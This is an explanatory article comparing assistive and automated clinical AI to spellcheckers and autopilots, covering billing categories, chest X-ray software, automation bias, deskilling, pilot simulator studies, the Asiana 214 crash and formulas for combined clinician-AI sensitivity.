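# Assistive and automated AI in clinical practice: the spellchecker and autopilot comparisons

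## Assistive and automated roles, and how to tell them apart

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient data, such as images, test results or notes, to produce a finding, score, recommendation or action. It has two broad roles, assistive and automated. Assistive AI supports a clinician's judgement, and its output takes effect only if a clinician also examines the case and acts on the output. Automated AI performs a task in the clinician's place, and its output takes effect without a clinician examining that case. A spellchecker is a familiar model for the assistive role because it marks a word and leaves the writer to decide whether to change it. An autopilot is a model for the automated role because it flies the aircraft until the pilot resumes control, which is called a takeover.

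The same kind of software can play different roles, depending on how a hospital uses it. Oxipit, founded in Lithuania in 2017, makes a program that detects 75 kinds of finding on chest X-rays and has had European certification since 2019, according to *Oxipit*, a profile by Sectra, the imaging company that bought the company in April 2026. A hospital can use such software in five ways. It can check finished reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested this use at two Dutch hospitals, with software that compares the radiologist's signed report with the image and flags findings the report leaves out. The software can also mark suspect areas while the radiologist reads the image, draft a report for the radiologist to edit, or sort the queue so that urgent cases come first. deepc's marketplace listing, *ChestEye*,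 offers both drafting and sorting in one product. Finally, the software can issue reports on its own. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes ChestLink, which signs off the X-rays it classes as normal without any radiologist reading them and sends the rest to the radiologists' worklist.

These are nominally separate products, but their underlying image analysis seems to differ little. According to Topff and colleagues, the company first trained the checking tool's algorithm for general detection and then repurposed it. Sectra lists 75 findings for both ChestLink and the original program. The products differ in who looks at the X-ray, when they look, and what happens in response to the software's output.

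### Four stages, and the degree of automation

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. On a hospital ward, a monitor gathers a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure. A program analyses these readings together and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Software that recommends an antibiotic chooses an action, and an infusion pump that starts the drug carries it out. Not every stage has to be automated. A doctor can choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and have software choose the dose.

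The degree of automation can also vary within a stage. At the choosing stage, the least automated system lists several options. A more automated one picks an option and proceeds unless someone vetoes it, and the most automated decides without asking anyone.

Degree of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to carrying out the action, the machine performs. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or reaches a later stage. It is a ranking with no units, and some pairs of tools can't be ranked. If one tool does a very thorough analysis and stops there, while another does little analysis but acts on it, nobody can say which is more automated without an agreed way to weigh one stage against another. For tools that can be ranked, experimenters have used the ranking to study how people cope when a machine fails.

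Under this scheme, marking an X-ray is analysis. Drafting a report goes further, because the draft includes a proposed conclusion, which a radiologist would otherwise have to choose. ChestLink reaches the last stage for the X-rays it classes as normal. Checking a finished report and marking an image during reading have about the same degree of automation, but they affect the radiologist differently. She has already formed her own opinion when she sees the checking tool's answer, whereas she may never form one if she reads the image with the marking tool.

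### The American billing categories

Medical billing codes provide another way to sort clinical AI. American insurers track and pay for medical services using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) publishes. Since 2022, an appendix to the code set has classed software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The panel that oversees the codes has accepted 43 with such a classification, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel revised the definitions in May 2026.

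Under the current wording of AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, software is assistive when it provides clinically relevant data without drawing conclusions or deriving a score, index or classification. A physician or other qualified professional must interpret the output and write the report. Augmentative software derives a score, index or classification that is more than a sum, an average or a measurement. The earlier version, AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), gives the example of estimating fractional flow reserve, which indicates how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow. Autonomous software both derives and interprets such parameters without a physician's concurrent involvement; the example is a retinal imaging test for eye disease in people with diabetes.

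The autonomous category has three levels:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a physician must use judgement to implement or reject it.
- At Level II an action is impending, and the software must allow "a reasonable opportunity to negate" it before it happens, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts the treatment itself, and the treatment continues unless a physician chooses to intervene. Physicians review its performance, typically over many interventions.

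The revision changed the criteria as well as the vocabulary. In 2025 the line between assistive and augmentative depended on whether the machine performed "analysis", and applicants had trouble finding that line. It now depends on whether the output contains a derived parameter. Level II used to cover software that "initiates" management with an opportunity for override, but in the current text that opportunity comes before the action.

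The AMA's terms do not match the two roles defined at the start. Level I "autonomous" software produces a recommendation that has no effect until a physician accepts it, and if the physician also examines the case, that is assistive use. "Automated" can also mislead, because in Appendix S it refers only to how the algorithm gets from input to output. In *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain that the group that wrote the original categories left the word out because it suggested mere efficiency. For example, software may measure volumes on every chest CT scan a hospital takes, although the measurement is of established use for only some of the patients.

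### Four questions that place a tool

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on robots in clinical care, recommends describing autonomy along four dimensions, including what the robot can do and who can override it, because a single label hides differences in human oversight. The same applies to software. Together, the stages and the billing levels suggest four questions to ask about any tool, and the answers are more informative than a category name.

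AI use is assistive if a clinician examines every case and automated if not. Examining a case means looking at the patient, the image or the record, not just the software's summary. Both kinds of use can occur within one product. With ChestLink, a clinician doesn't examine the X-rays that the software classes as normal but does examine the others. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of automated decisions in medicine, has a middle category for such systems, which make the medical decision but ask for human input in some cases.

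It matters whether the clinician judges before or after seeing the software's output, but neither the four stages nor the billing categories capture this. A radiologist who has already committed to an opinion can compare it with the software's answer. The drawback of showing her the answer afterwards is that a correction arrives once the report has gone out, although Oxipit now runs its checking tool in near-real time, according to its *Improve Diagnostic Quality*.

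The AMA's levels depend largely on what happens if the clinician does nothing. If a physician ignores a Level I recommendation, the patient's treatment stays as it was, but a Level III system goes ahead with treatment unless the physician intervenes.

The AMA requires a "reasonable" opportunity to intervene at Level II but gives no figure, so whether there is enough time depends on the ward as much as on the software. For example, a nurse in another room can't act on an alert that allows ten seconds to stop a drug.

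| Use of the X-ray software | Clinician examines every case? | Judges before or after the output? | If the clinician does nothing | Time to intervene? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the finished report | Yes | Before | The original report stands | Yes, but the report is already in use | Assistive |
| Marks the image during reading | Yes | With the marks in view | No report goes out | Yes | Assistive |
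| Drafts the report | Only if the radiologist opens and reads the image | Usually after | The draft stays unsigned | Yes, until signature | Assistive if the radiologist examines the image |
| Sorts the queue | Yes, sooner or later | After the sorting | The software's order stands | Only if someone looks down the list | Automated for the order, not for the reading |
| Issues normal reports alone | No | No clinician judges | The report goes out | Not before it goes out | Automated |

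Sorting is hard to classify as assistive or automated. A radiologist still reads every case, which suggests an assistive role, but the software sets the order before anyone has examined the cases. If it ranks a patient with a collapsed lung low, that patient will wait at the bottom of the list.

The role in the top row carries the least risk, as the Dutch figures show. Topff and colleagues ran the checking tool over 25,104 chest X-rays with their signed reports, and it flagged a discrepancy in 5,289 (21.1%). A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed the flags and passed on 47 that looked like clinically relevant misses. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or about one for every 151 flags. A false flag took a few seconds of a radiologist's time and left the original report unchanged. In the bottom row, a false "normal" goes straight into the patient's record, and the number of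 automated reports could be large. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), ChestLink can automate 15 to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution.

### Terms for errors and for skill

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Suppose 1,000 people have chest X-rays, 100 of them have a disease, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 90 of the diseased people and misses 10. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 90, so half of its flags are false. If the software only marks images, a radiologist still reads all 1,000 and may catch the ten missed cases. If it issues normal reports without a radiologist, those ten people receive normal reports. The Dutch study could not measure sensitivity because its reviewers looked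 only at flagged cases, so they could not find nodules that both the radiologist and the software had missed.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of one's own examination, as when a radiologist barely looks at an X-ray because the software has put no marks on it. It can cause an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the radiologist passes over a small unmarked pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). It can also cause a commission error, which is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when a doctor orders a CT scan because the software marked the shadow of a nipple as a nodule. Because a clinician and a machine can make the same mistake independently, a researcher has to know how well the clinician does the task without the AI before attributing a mistake to the machine's influence.

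The remaining terms concern what happens to unaided performance over time. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that the clinician once had. For example, an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth) might be lower without the software than it was before she started using it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work during training, as with a resident who has only edited drafts and cannot report an X-ray when the system is down. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit or belief from the AI's errors, as when a trainee repeatedly sees the software label old scars as pneumonia and starts to do the same.

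Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, regard never-skilling as more insidious than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier competence to fall back on. They also argue that worries about deskilling become legitimate only once a task is completely automated. This is hard to accept because their own definition attributes deskilling to reduced practice or overreliance, and a clinician can over-rely on an assistive tool.

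### Why a signature does not settle the role

A hospital that wants to call a tool assistive can cite the clinician's name at the foot of the report, but the name establishes only who is responsible, not that anyone examined the case. Definitions in the literature sometimes don't clearly separate responsibility from examination. Oettl and colleagues, for example, define augmentation as AI that gives recommendations "while clinicians retain full responsibility for interpretation and action", but a radiologist could keep full responsibility for a hundred images without opening any of them.

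Suppose a clinician has a hundred drafted reports to sign before lunch. If she opens each image and forms a view of it, the drafting tool is assistive. If she only reads each draft, finds it plausible and signs, the software's conclusion takes effect without a clinician examining the case, and the tool is in practice automated. The software, the vendor's label and the hospital's policy are the same in both cases. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, describe this as a slide from independent evaluator to "procedural confirmer", and argue that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it. The same difficulty arises in law, because European device rules use the manufacturer's intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it,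 while the software's practical influence, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, depends on users' behaviour.

Time saved is a weak clue to whether an AI's role is assistive or automated. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports a trial with 296 patients in which AI assistance, including generated reports, cut interpretation time by 18.3% and raised report quality scores. The time might have been saved on typing or on looking at the images, and the overall figure doesn't show which. The vendor's radiologist in the Dutch study spent about three seconds on each flag, which was probably enough, since most of the flags were obviously false and another radiologist had already read every image in full. Three seconds would probably not be enough to check a drafted report, because no other clinician would have looked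 at the image.

Counting how often clinicians agree with the software doesn't help much to tell the two roles apart, because they would nearly always agree if the software were excellent or if they had stopped checking it. The difference can be seen only in cases where the software is wrong, when a radiologist who has examined the image has some chance of refusing to sign.

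## What spellcheckers and autopilots do to their users

Spellcheckers offer a cheap way to study what people do when software is wrong. A researcher can plant errors in a text, note which ones the software flags, and count what remains after a person has edited it. In an American experiment published in 2005, 65 university students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 of them with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five examples of each of these problems:

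- real errors that Word flagged
- correct passages that Word flagged as errors
- real errors that Word did not flag, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

The researchers also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers, using their verbal scores on university admission tests.

The checker helped both groups leave fewer of the errors it flagged in the letter, and the weaker writers improved enough to match the stronger ones. But both groups also followed its false flags and introduced errors into correct passages, and the stronger writers were no better at resisting these flags than the weaker ones. The sentence "Multiple regression was run", which refers to a statistical method, shows how this can happen. Word suggests "regressions", and a writer who accepts then sees a flag on "was". Accepting that change too produces "Multiple regressions were run", which is grammatical but means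 something else.

The result for unflagged errors surprised the researchers. With the checker off, stronger writers found many more of these errors than weaker writers did. With it on, the stronger writers left about twice as many in the letter and lost their advantage. Missing these errors was an error of omission, while the spoiled passages were errors of commission.

Good writers may still be better off with the checker on, because an assistive tool can make its users less careful and still reduce errors overall if it is accurate enough. The effect depends on the share of errors the tool flags, which was half in the letter. Suppose a text has 100 errors, all equally hard to spot, and a good writer working alone misses 20 of them. With a checker, she corrects everything it flags but misses 40% of the unflagged errors, twice her usual rate. If the checker flags 95 errors, she misses two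 of the other five, so the text ends up with two errors instead of 20. If it flags only 50, she misses 20 of the other 50, as many as she would have missed alone, even before counting the correct passages she has spoiled.

The researchers thought the stronger writers had behaved as if they were lazy and stopped hunting for errors. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) suggest another explanation in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. A good speller who hesitates over a difficult word may take the lack of a flag as evidence that it is right. A poor speller would have missed the word anyway, so the missing flag makes no difference to her. The experiment with Word doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers counted the errors left in the letter but didn't record where the students looked. A reminder to be careful might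 help a writer who has stopped looking, but probably not one who is already looking at the word and takes the lack of a flag as confirmation.

### The best setting depends on the user

Alerting software typically estimates the likelihood of an error and raises a flag when the estimate passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more errors but produces more false flags. Gadala and colleagues tested whether the same threshold suits everyone. Each of their 47 participants edited four passages of about 650 words, two easy and two difficult, with a simulated spellchecker that highlighted words in red and offered no corrections. In an easy passage, the sensitive and more specific settings each made nine mistakes. The sensitive setting flagged all 13 misspellings along with nine correct words, while the more specific one missed six misspellings and flagged three correct words.

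Stronger editors left 30% fewer errors in the easy passages with the sensitive setting than with the specific one, and did about equally well with both on the difficult passages. Weaker editors did better with the specific setting on the easy passages and with the sensitive setting on the difficult ones.

The evidence for this pattern is uneven. Gadala and colleagues tested the link between ability and setting in eight ways, and only one result was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The evidence is stronger that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together. Three of the four tests of this were significant, including both that measured ability with a separate dictation exercise.

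Thirty-five participants preferred one of the two settings, but they weren't significantly more likely to choose the one they had done better with, and good spellers chose no better than poor ones. Good spellers also wrongly changed about as many correct words as poor spellers, an average of 7.3 over the four passages compared with 7.6. As in the experiment with Word, knowing how to spell helped people find errors but did little to stop them from changing correct text.

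Gadala and colleagues used spellchecking as a low-cost stand-in for more critical alerting tools, including the software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They argue that in both tasks the user detects a pattern, then weighs their own impression against what they know of the tool's mistakes. They also point to a similar result in mammography, where the performance of the more able readers suffered most when the software missed something. These parallels are a reason to look for the same effects in radiology, but not to copy the spellchecker's settings. Gadala and colleagues say the balance between helpful and harmful effects has to be measured separately for each tool, with its real users.

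### What spellcheckers teach

These experiments measured how people perform while using the software. Whether they also learn anything from it seems to depend on what the software shows them.

A study published in 2017 compared four conditions for students learning English as a second language: no aid, a red underline beneath misspelled words, a drop-down list of corrections, and a dictionary. All three aids taught students to detect errors, and they could still do so later and in new contexts. The drop-down list and the dictionary, which unlike the underline provide the correct spelling, also taught students to correct errors. On a delayed test of this skill, students in those two conditions did significantly better than those with no aid.

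The researchers concluded that students learn more when they make the effort to search for the right word. Their results fit this only partly, because choosing from a list takes less effort than looking a word up, yet both worked. In both cases, the student sees the correct spelling and has to pick it out herself.

A Dutch experiment with younger children suggests that the quality of the suggestions matters too. In *Learning to spell in second grade using the spelling checker* (2007), second-grade students typed words with no feedback, with feedback on whether each word was right, or with that feedback plus suggestions when the word was wrong. They learned something even without feedback, but either kind of feedback improved their spelling substantially more. Suggestions helped more with native Dutch words than with words of foreign origin, for which the spellchecker's suggestions were much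 worse. Right-or-wrong feedback alone helped equally with both types of word.

So writers learned to detect errors when the spellchecker only flagged them, and to correct errors when it made good suggestions. Neither study included autocorrect, which replaces a word before the writer can choose. That would have been the most interesting comparison with automated AI, since the writer may never notice that she made a mistake.

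### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The autopilot is one of several automatic systems in an airliner. It moves the flight controls, while an autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the plane's position and directs it from one point to the next, and an alerting system reports failures. A flight director displays the control movements needed to follow the route, and the pilot makes them. The flight director is closer to an assistive tool, so a modern cockpit contains both assistive and automated systems.

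A pilot using an autopilot mostly supervises it. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. Designers automate a task because they regard people as slow and unreliable, but they leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, so a machine that seldom fails is hard to supervise. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look reasonable.

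The operator's other job is to take over when something goes wrong. Abnormal situations demand more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than someone who does the job by hand every day. She also has to work out what is going on before she can act. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators will hardly ever have to step in.

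### What airline pilots kept and lost

If Bainbridge is right, pilots who rely on automation will lose skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for such losses by testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with and without the automatic systems. The pilots had all learned to fly on basic instruments and had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in automated aircraft. Eleven still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two did so with the flight director off as well, and none of them ever practised navigating without the computer.

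The pilots' hand flying held up fairly well. On arrival at the airport, they almost never strayed off course. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 23% of cases when flying by hand with the flight director, 15% when flying by hand without it, and 8% on autopilot, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble during the busy moments of abandoning a landing and climbing away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

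The pilots were much worse at navigating. With the computer off, they had to find their way by radio beacons and a paper chart, and only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. They went wrong because they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude on the chart. They still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of them tuned the beacon correctly.

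Casner and colleagues also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced the failures.

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence | Pilots who diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
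| Unreliable airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each problem. Many then kept following the faulty instrument without checking a second one that showed the right reading. The airspeed failure was the hardest to handle, because no instrument still gave a reliable speed. All but one pilot triggered the stall warning, and half triggered it at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings did no better than the others, possibly because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

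The experiment couldn't show that automation caused these weaknesses, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they started using automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand. The tasks may simply have been hard. Some support for skill loss comes from an older study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight. The airline pilots showed a similar split, but in the older study it came after a known period without practice.

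Airline pilots sit in front of the navigation computer on every flight, and under the rules they are expected to check its work. To find out whether they follow along, Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56).

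Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who don't follow the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation between daydreaming and poor navigation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The pilots who daydreamed may also have been weaker navigators to begin with.

They doubt that flying by hand with the flight director on is enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. This bears on assistive tools because the pilot makes every control movement herself, but the flight director has already calculated what each movement should be.

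### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* shows how monitoring can fail even with several trained people in the cockpit.

The plane was too high on its approach. The pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the plane was below the altitude set in the system, so it started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle into a "hold" mode that no longer controlled the plane's speed. He, the instructor monitoring him, and a third pilot observing all missed the change.

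At 500 feet the speed was correct for landing, but it was falling quickly. The engines were idling and the plane was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have been right. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at this point. At about 200 feet they noticed they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer do it.

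The autothrottle worked as designed in this accident, but the crew misunderstood what it was doing. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said they had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation. It also criticised the manufacturer's documentation, the airline's training and the instructor's supervision. The accident is good evidence that a crew can fail to notice that a machine has stopped doing a task, but weaker evidence that automation had eroded the crew's flying skills, because the pilot's training in visual approaches had been inadequate.

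### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined whether a higher degree of automation makes failures harder to handle, which a single accident can't show. It compared more and less automated versions of the same system in tasks such as air traffic control, process control and drone control.

The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation based on comparing every pair of versions, to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if people always perform better with the more automated version in a pair, −1 if they always perform worse, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern. Averaged across experiments, tau was +0.51 when the automation worked properly and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by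 hand. People also tended to understand the situation less well when automation was higher (−0.29). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, so a value of −0.34 doesn't indicate whether people performed slightly or much worse after a breakdown. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most used students as operators.

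A separate part of the meta-analysis covered six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that also chose an action. The trade-off there was much steeper, with tau at +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers think that people who still choose the action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. If the same holds in a hospital, moving from software that marks an X-ray to software that drafts the conclusion is a bigger step than it looks. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, so it would be rash to treat this boundary as established. The meta-analysis also found no safe middle level of automation, since each increase seemed to bring some benefit in normal use and some harm in a breakdown.

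Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the lumberjack effect in 2019 with data from professional nuclear plant operators, who used a computerised system to guide them through test procedures in a realistic simulation. The operators handled failures no worse when the system was more automated, and on one measure their awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

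Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who ran the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the system guiding the operators kept working. Good software should help people deal with a stuck valve, so the result doesn't show how they would cope if the software itself gave bad advice. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off. It measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. And the operators' own ratings of how out of touch they felt with the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

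The objection about the valve is convincing, and the same distinction applies in medicine. A patient's sudden deterioration while the monitoring software works correctly is a different test from a false report by the software that the patient is stable. Wickens and colleagues' complaint that the study had only eight crews in each condition is weaker, because many of the experiments in their own meta-analysis were also small. They concede that the meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in realistic settings, and they leave open whether the effect holds there.

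### The "digital copilot"

Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, think medicine can learn from aviation but should not copy the autopilot. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, their 2026 article, proposes that clinicians treat AI as a "digital copilot". The clinician remains in command and is accountable for the overall judgement, while the software contributes speed, consistency and pattern recognition.

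Ong and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which automation erodes people's skills, which makes them need more automation. They observe that very few medical algorithms work entirely on their own, so the choice is rarely between full autonomy and none. They describe clinical work on two scales, the level of automation and the clinician's agency, meaning her ability to exercise her own judgement. High automation with low agency leads to complacency. Agency can also be low when automation is low, for example when a clinician has to follow a rigid protocol. They want both automation and agency to be high, and they suggest training and regular practice without AI as ways to get there.

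This idea is attractive because it doesn't treat the amount of automation as all that matters. A pilot who uses the autopilot but regularly checks the fuel and altitude against the flight plan is in a better position than one who doesn't check, even though the autopilot does the same work for both. Casner's results on mind-wandering are consistent with this.

It is less clear that high automation and high agency can coexist for long. The lumberjack effect suggests that they conflict, particularly once the machine chooses the action, and Ong and colleagues offer no experiment in which clinicians kept both. The word "copilot" may also overstate what the AI can do. A human copilot has trained for the same job, can look out of the window and can explain why she disagrees. Even then the arrangement can fail, as it did on Flight 214, where the pilot flying had a qualified instructor beside him.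 A hospital could also call almost any product a copilot, including one whose reports nobody checks.

Ong and colleagues accept a broader objection, that patients vary far more than aircraft do. Planes of the same model are built to the same standard, whereas two patients with the same disease can differ in anatomy, other illnesses and response to treatment. Patients also make their own decisions, unlike passengers on a flight. Aviation has strong central bodies that investigate accidents and enforce rules, while healthcare is more fragmented. Ong and colleagues therefore offer aviation as a source of principles rather than a model to copy exactly.

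In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus (2026) responds to a doctor who was impressed by an automatic landing in fog and wondered when medicine would handle its trickiest diagnoses the same way. Lazarus argues that automatic landing works because the runway is fixed, the physics is predictable and there are exact rules for when to use it. In a difficult medical case, the facts keep changing and people may not even agree on the goal. He regards handing such a case to a machine as abdication.

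This argument is persuasive for difficult diagnoses, which the doctor on the plane had in mind, but less so against all automated AI. Automatic landing is a narrow task with tested limits, and some medical tasks may be narrow enough to resemble it. For those tasks, the variety among patients becomes a practical question of whether the software has been tested on patients like those it will be used on, and whether it can detect a case outside its limits. Ong and colleagues note that an automatic landing system has a maximum crosswind, above which pilots may not use it. It is an open question whether developers can set comparably clear limits for the language models behind some newer clinical tools.

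### How far each comparison holds

The spellchecker is a good model of how assistive software affects the way users read the text it doesn't mark, as well as the text it does. In the experiment with Word, the best writers noticed less with the tool on, although people tend to assume that an assistive tool can only add to what the user sees.

The spellchecker comparison understates how hard it can be to check clinical AI. A writer who doubts a flag can usually check a dictionary in a few seconds, but a radiologist who doubts a mark on an X-ray may need another scan or have to wait months to see whether the shadow grows. Spelling errors are also mostly harmless, so writers have little reason to check as carefully as radiologists should. It is therefore risky to assume that radiologists would be as careless as students or could correct mistakes as easily.

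Timing also matters. In the spellchecking experiments with students and other adults, people saw the flags while they edited, much as radiologists see software's marks while they read an X-ray. The Dutch hospitals' tool checks signed reports, which is closer to how early spellcheckers worked, since writers ran them only after finishing a draft. The experiments give no reason to think that a check at that stage would make the original reading worse, unless radiologists began to rely on it while reading.

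As the autopilot comparison suggests, handing over routine work changes the work that remains. The pilots in the simulator could still fly, but they struggled to keep track of the flight and to resolve conflicting readings. A clinician would need roughly the same abilities when an AI system fails or gives an answer that doesn't fit the patient.

The main fault of the autopilot comparison is that it makes automated AI sound better supervised than it is. Every flight has a pilot in the cockpit, with instruments that continuously show the plane's speed and height, and she can take the controls before anything has gone wrong. When ChestLink reports an X-ray as normal, no radiologist is looking at the X-ray. A wrong report looks the same as a correct one, so people may never know to step in.

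## How clinicians catch or miss errors in AI advice

A clinician who examines every case has a chance to stop a software mistake before it affects the patient. Whether she does depends on several steps between the software's analysis and her decision. These steps are easiest to see in breast screening, where most of the experiments have been done.

A radiographer takes a mammogram, and the software scores each suspicious region and marks those that score above a threshold. The reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, searches the image, judges what she finds and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

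Mistakes can occur at any of these steps. A poor image may hide a cancer from both the software and the reader. If the threshold is too high, the software won't mark a region with a middling score. The reader may then search that region less thoroughly, or see the cancer and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. She may also dismiss a correct mark.

In ultrasound, mistakes can enter even earlier. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review by Li and Wang (2026), distinguishes experiments with readers from live scanning, where the operator selects the images that the software receives. If she never captures a good view of a nodule, the software can't correct her. It is unclear how operators respond to bad advice while scanning. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment comparable to those in mammography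 has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

### The sensitivity of a clinician and software together

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treat the user and the software as a single system whose reliability depends on both. A simple formula gives the share of diseased cases that the two find together:

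team sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Here, s is the AI's sensitivity, a is the share of its correct flags that the clinician accepts, and u is the share of its misses that she finds. The formula counts the cancers that the AI flags and she accepts, plus those that the AI misses and she finds.

Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and an AI with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 90 of them. A clinician who accepts 95% of these correct flags catches 85.5 cancers on average. If she also finds 60% of the ten the AI missed, her total is 91.5. If she relies on the AI so much that she finds only 30% of those ten, her total is 88.5, fewer than the 90 the AI flagged.

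The break-even point is the value of u at which the pair does exactly as well as the AI alone:

s × a + (1 − s) × u = s

u = s × (1 − a) / (1 − s) = 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.45

The clinician rejects 4.5 of the AI's correct flags, so she has to find 4.5 of the ten cancers it missed to match the AI's sensitivity. This gets harder as the AI's sensitivity rises. If it were 0.95 and she still accepted 95% of the correct flags, she would have to find 95% of the cancers the AI missed.

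A clinician working with an AI may find fewer cancers than the AI would alone but still more than she would alone. Suppose the AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. Without it, she would find 85% of those 90 and 60% of the other 10, or 82.5 in all. With it, she finds 95% of the 90 but only 30% of the other 10, or 88.5 in all. Relying on the AI makes her miss three cancers she would have found alone, but its flags lead her to nine she would otherwise have missed.

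A clinician's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of an AI tool's errors the clinician will catch. In an article in Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI tool that detects 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists who detect 90%. He expects the radiologists to find some of the nodules that the tool misses. If their mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, they would find 90% of its misses, and together they would find 99.5% of all nodules. But a faint or unusual nodule is likely to be hard for both, so the radiologists would probably find less than 90% of the tool's misses.

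In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues divided 60 cancers from mammography data into easy and difficult ones according to how many readers missed them. The six most discriminating readers found 92% of the easy cancers without help but only 40% of the difficult ones. The software found 82% of the easy cancers and 27% of the difficult ones. A low u may therefore mean only that the cases the AI misses are difficult.

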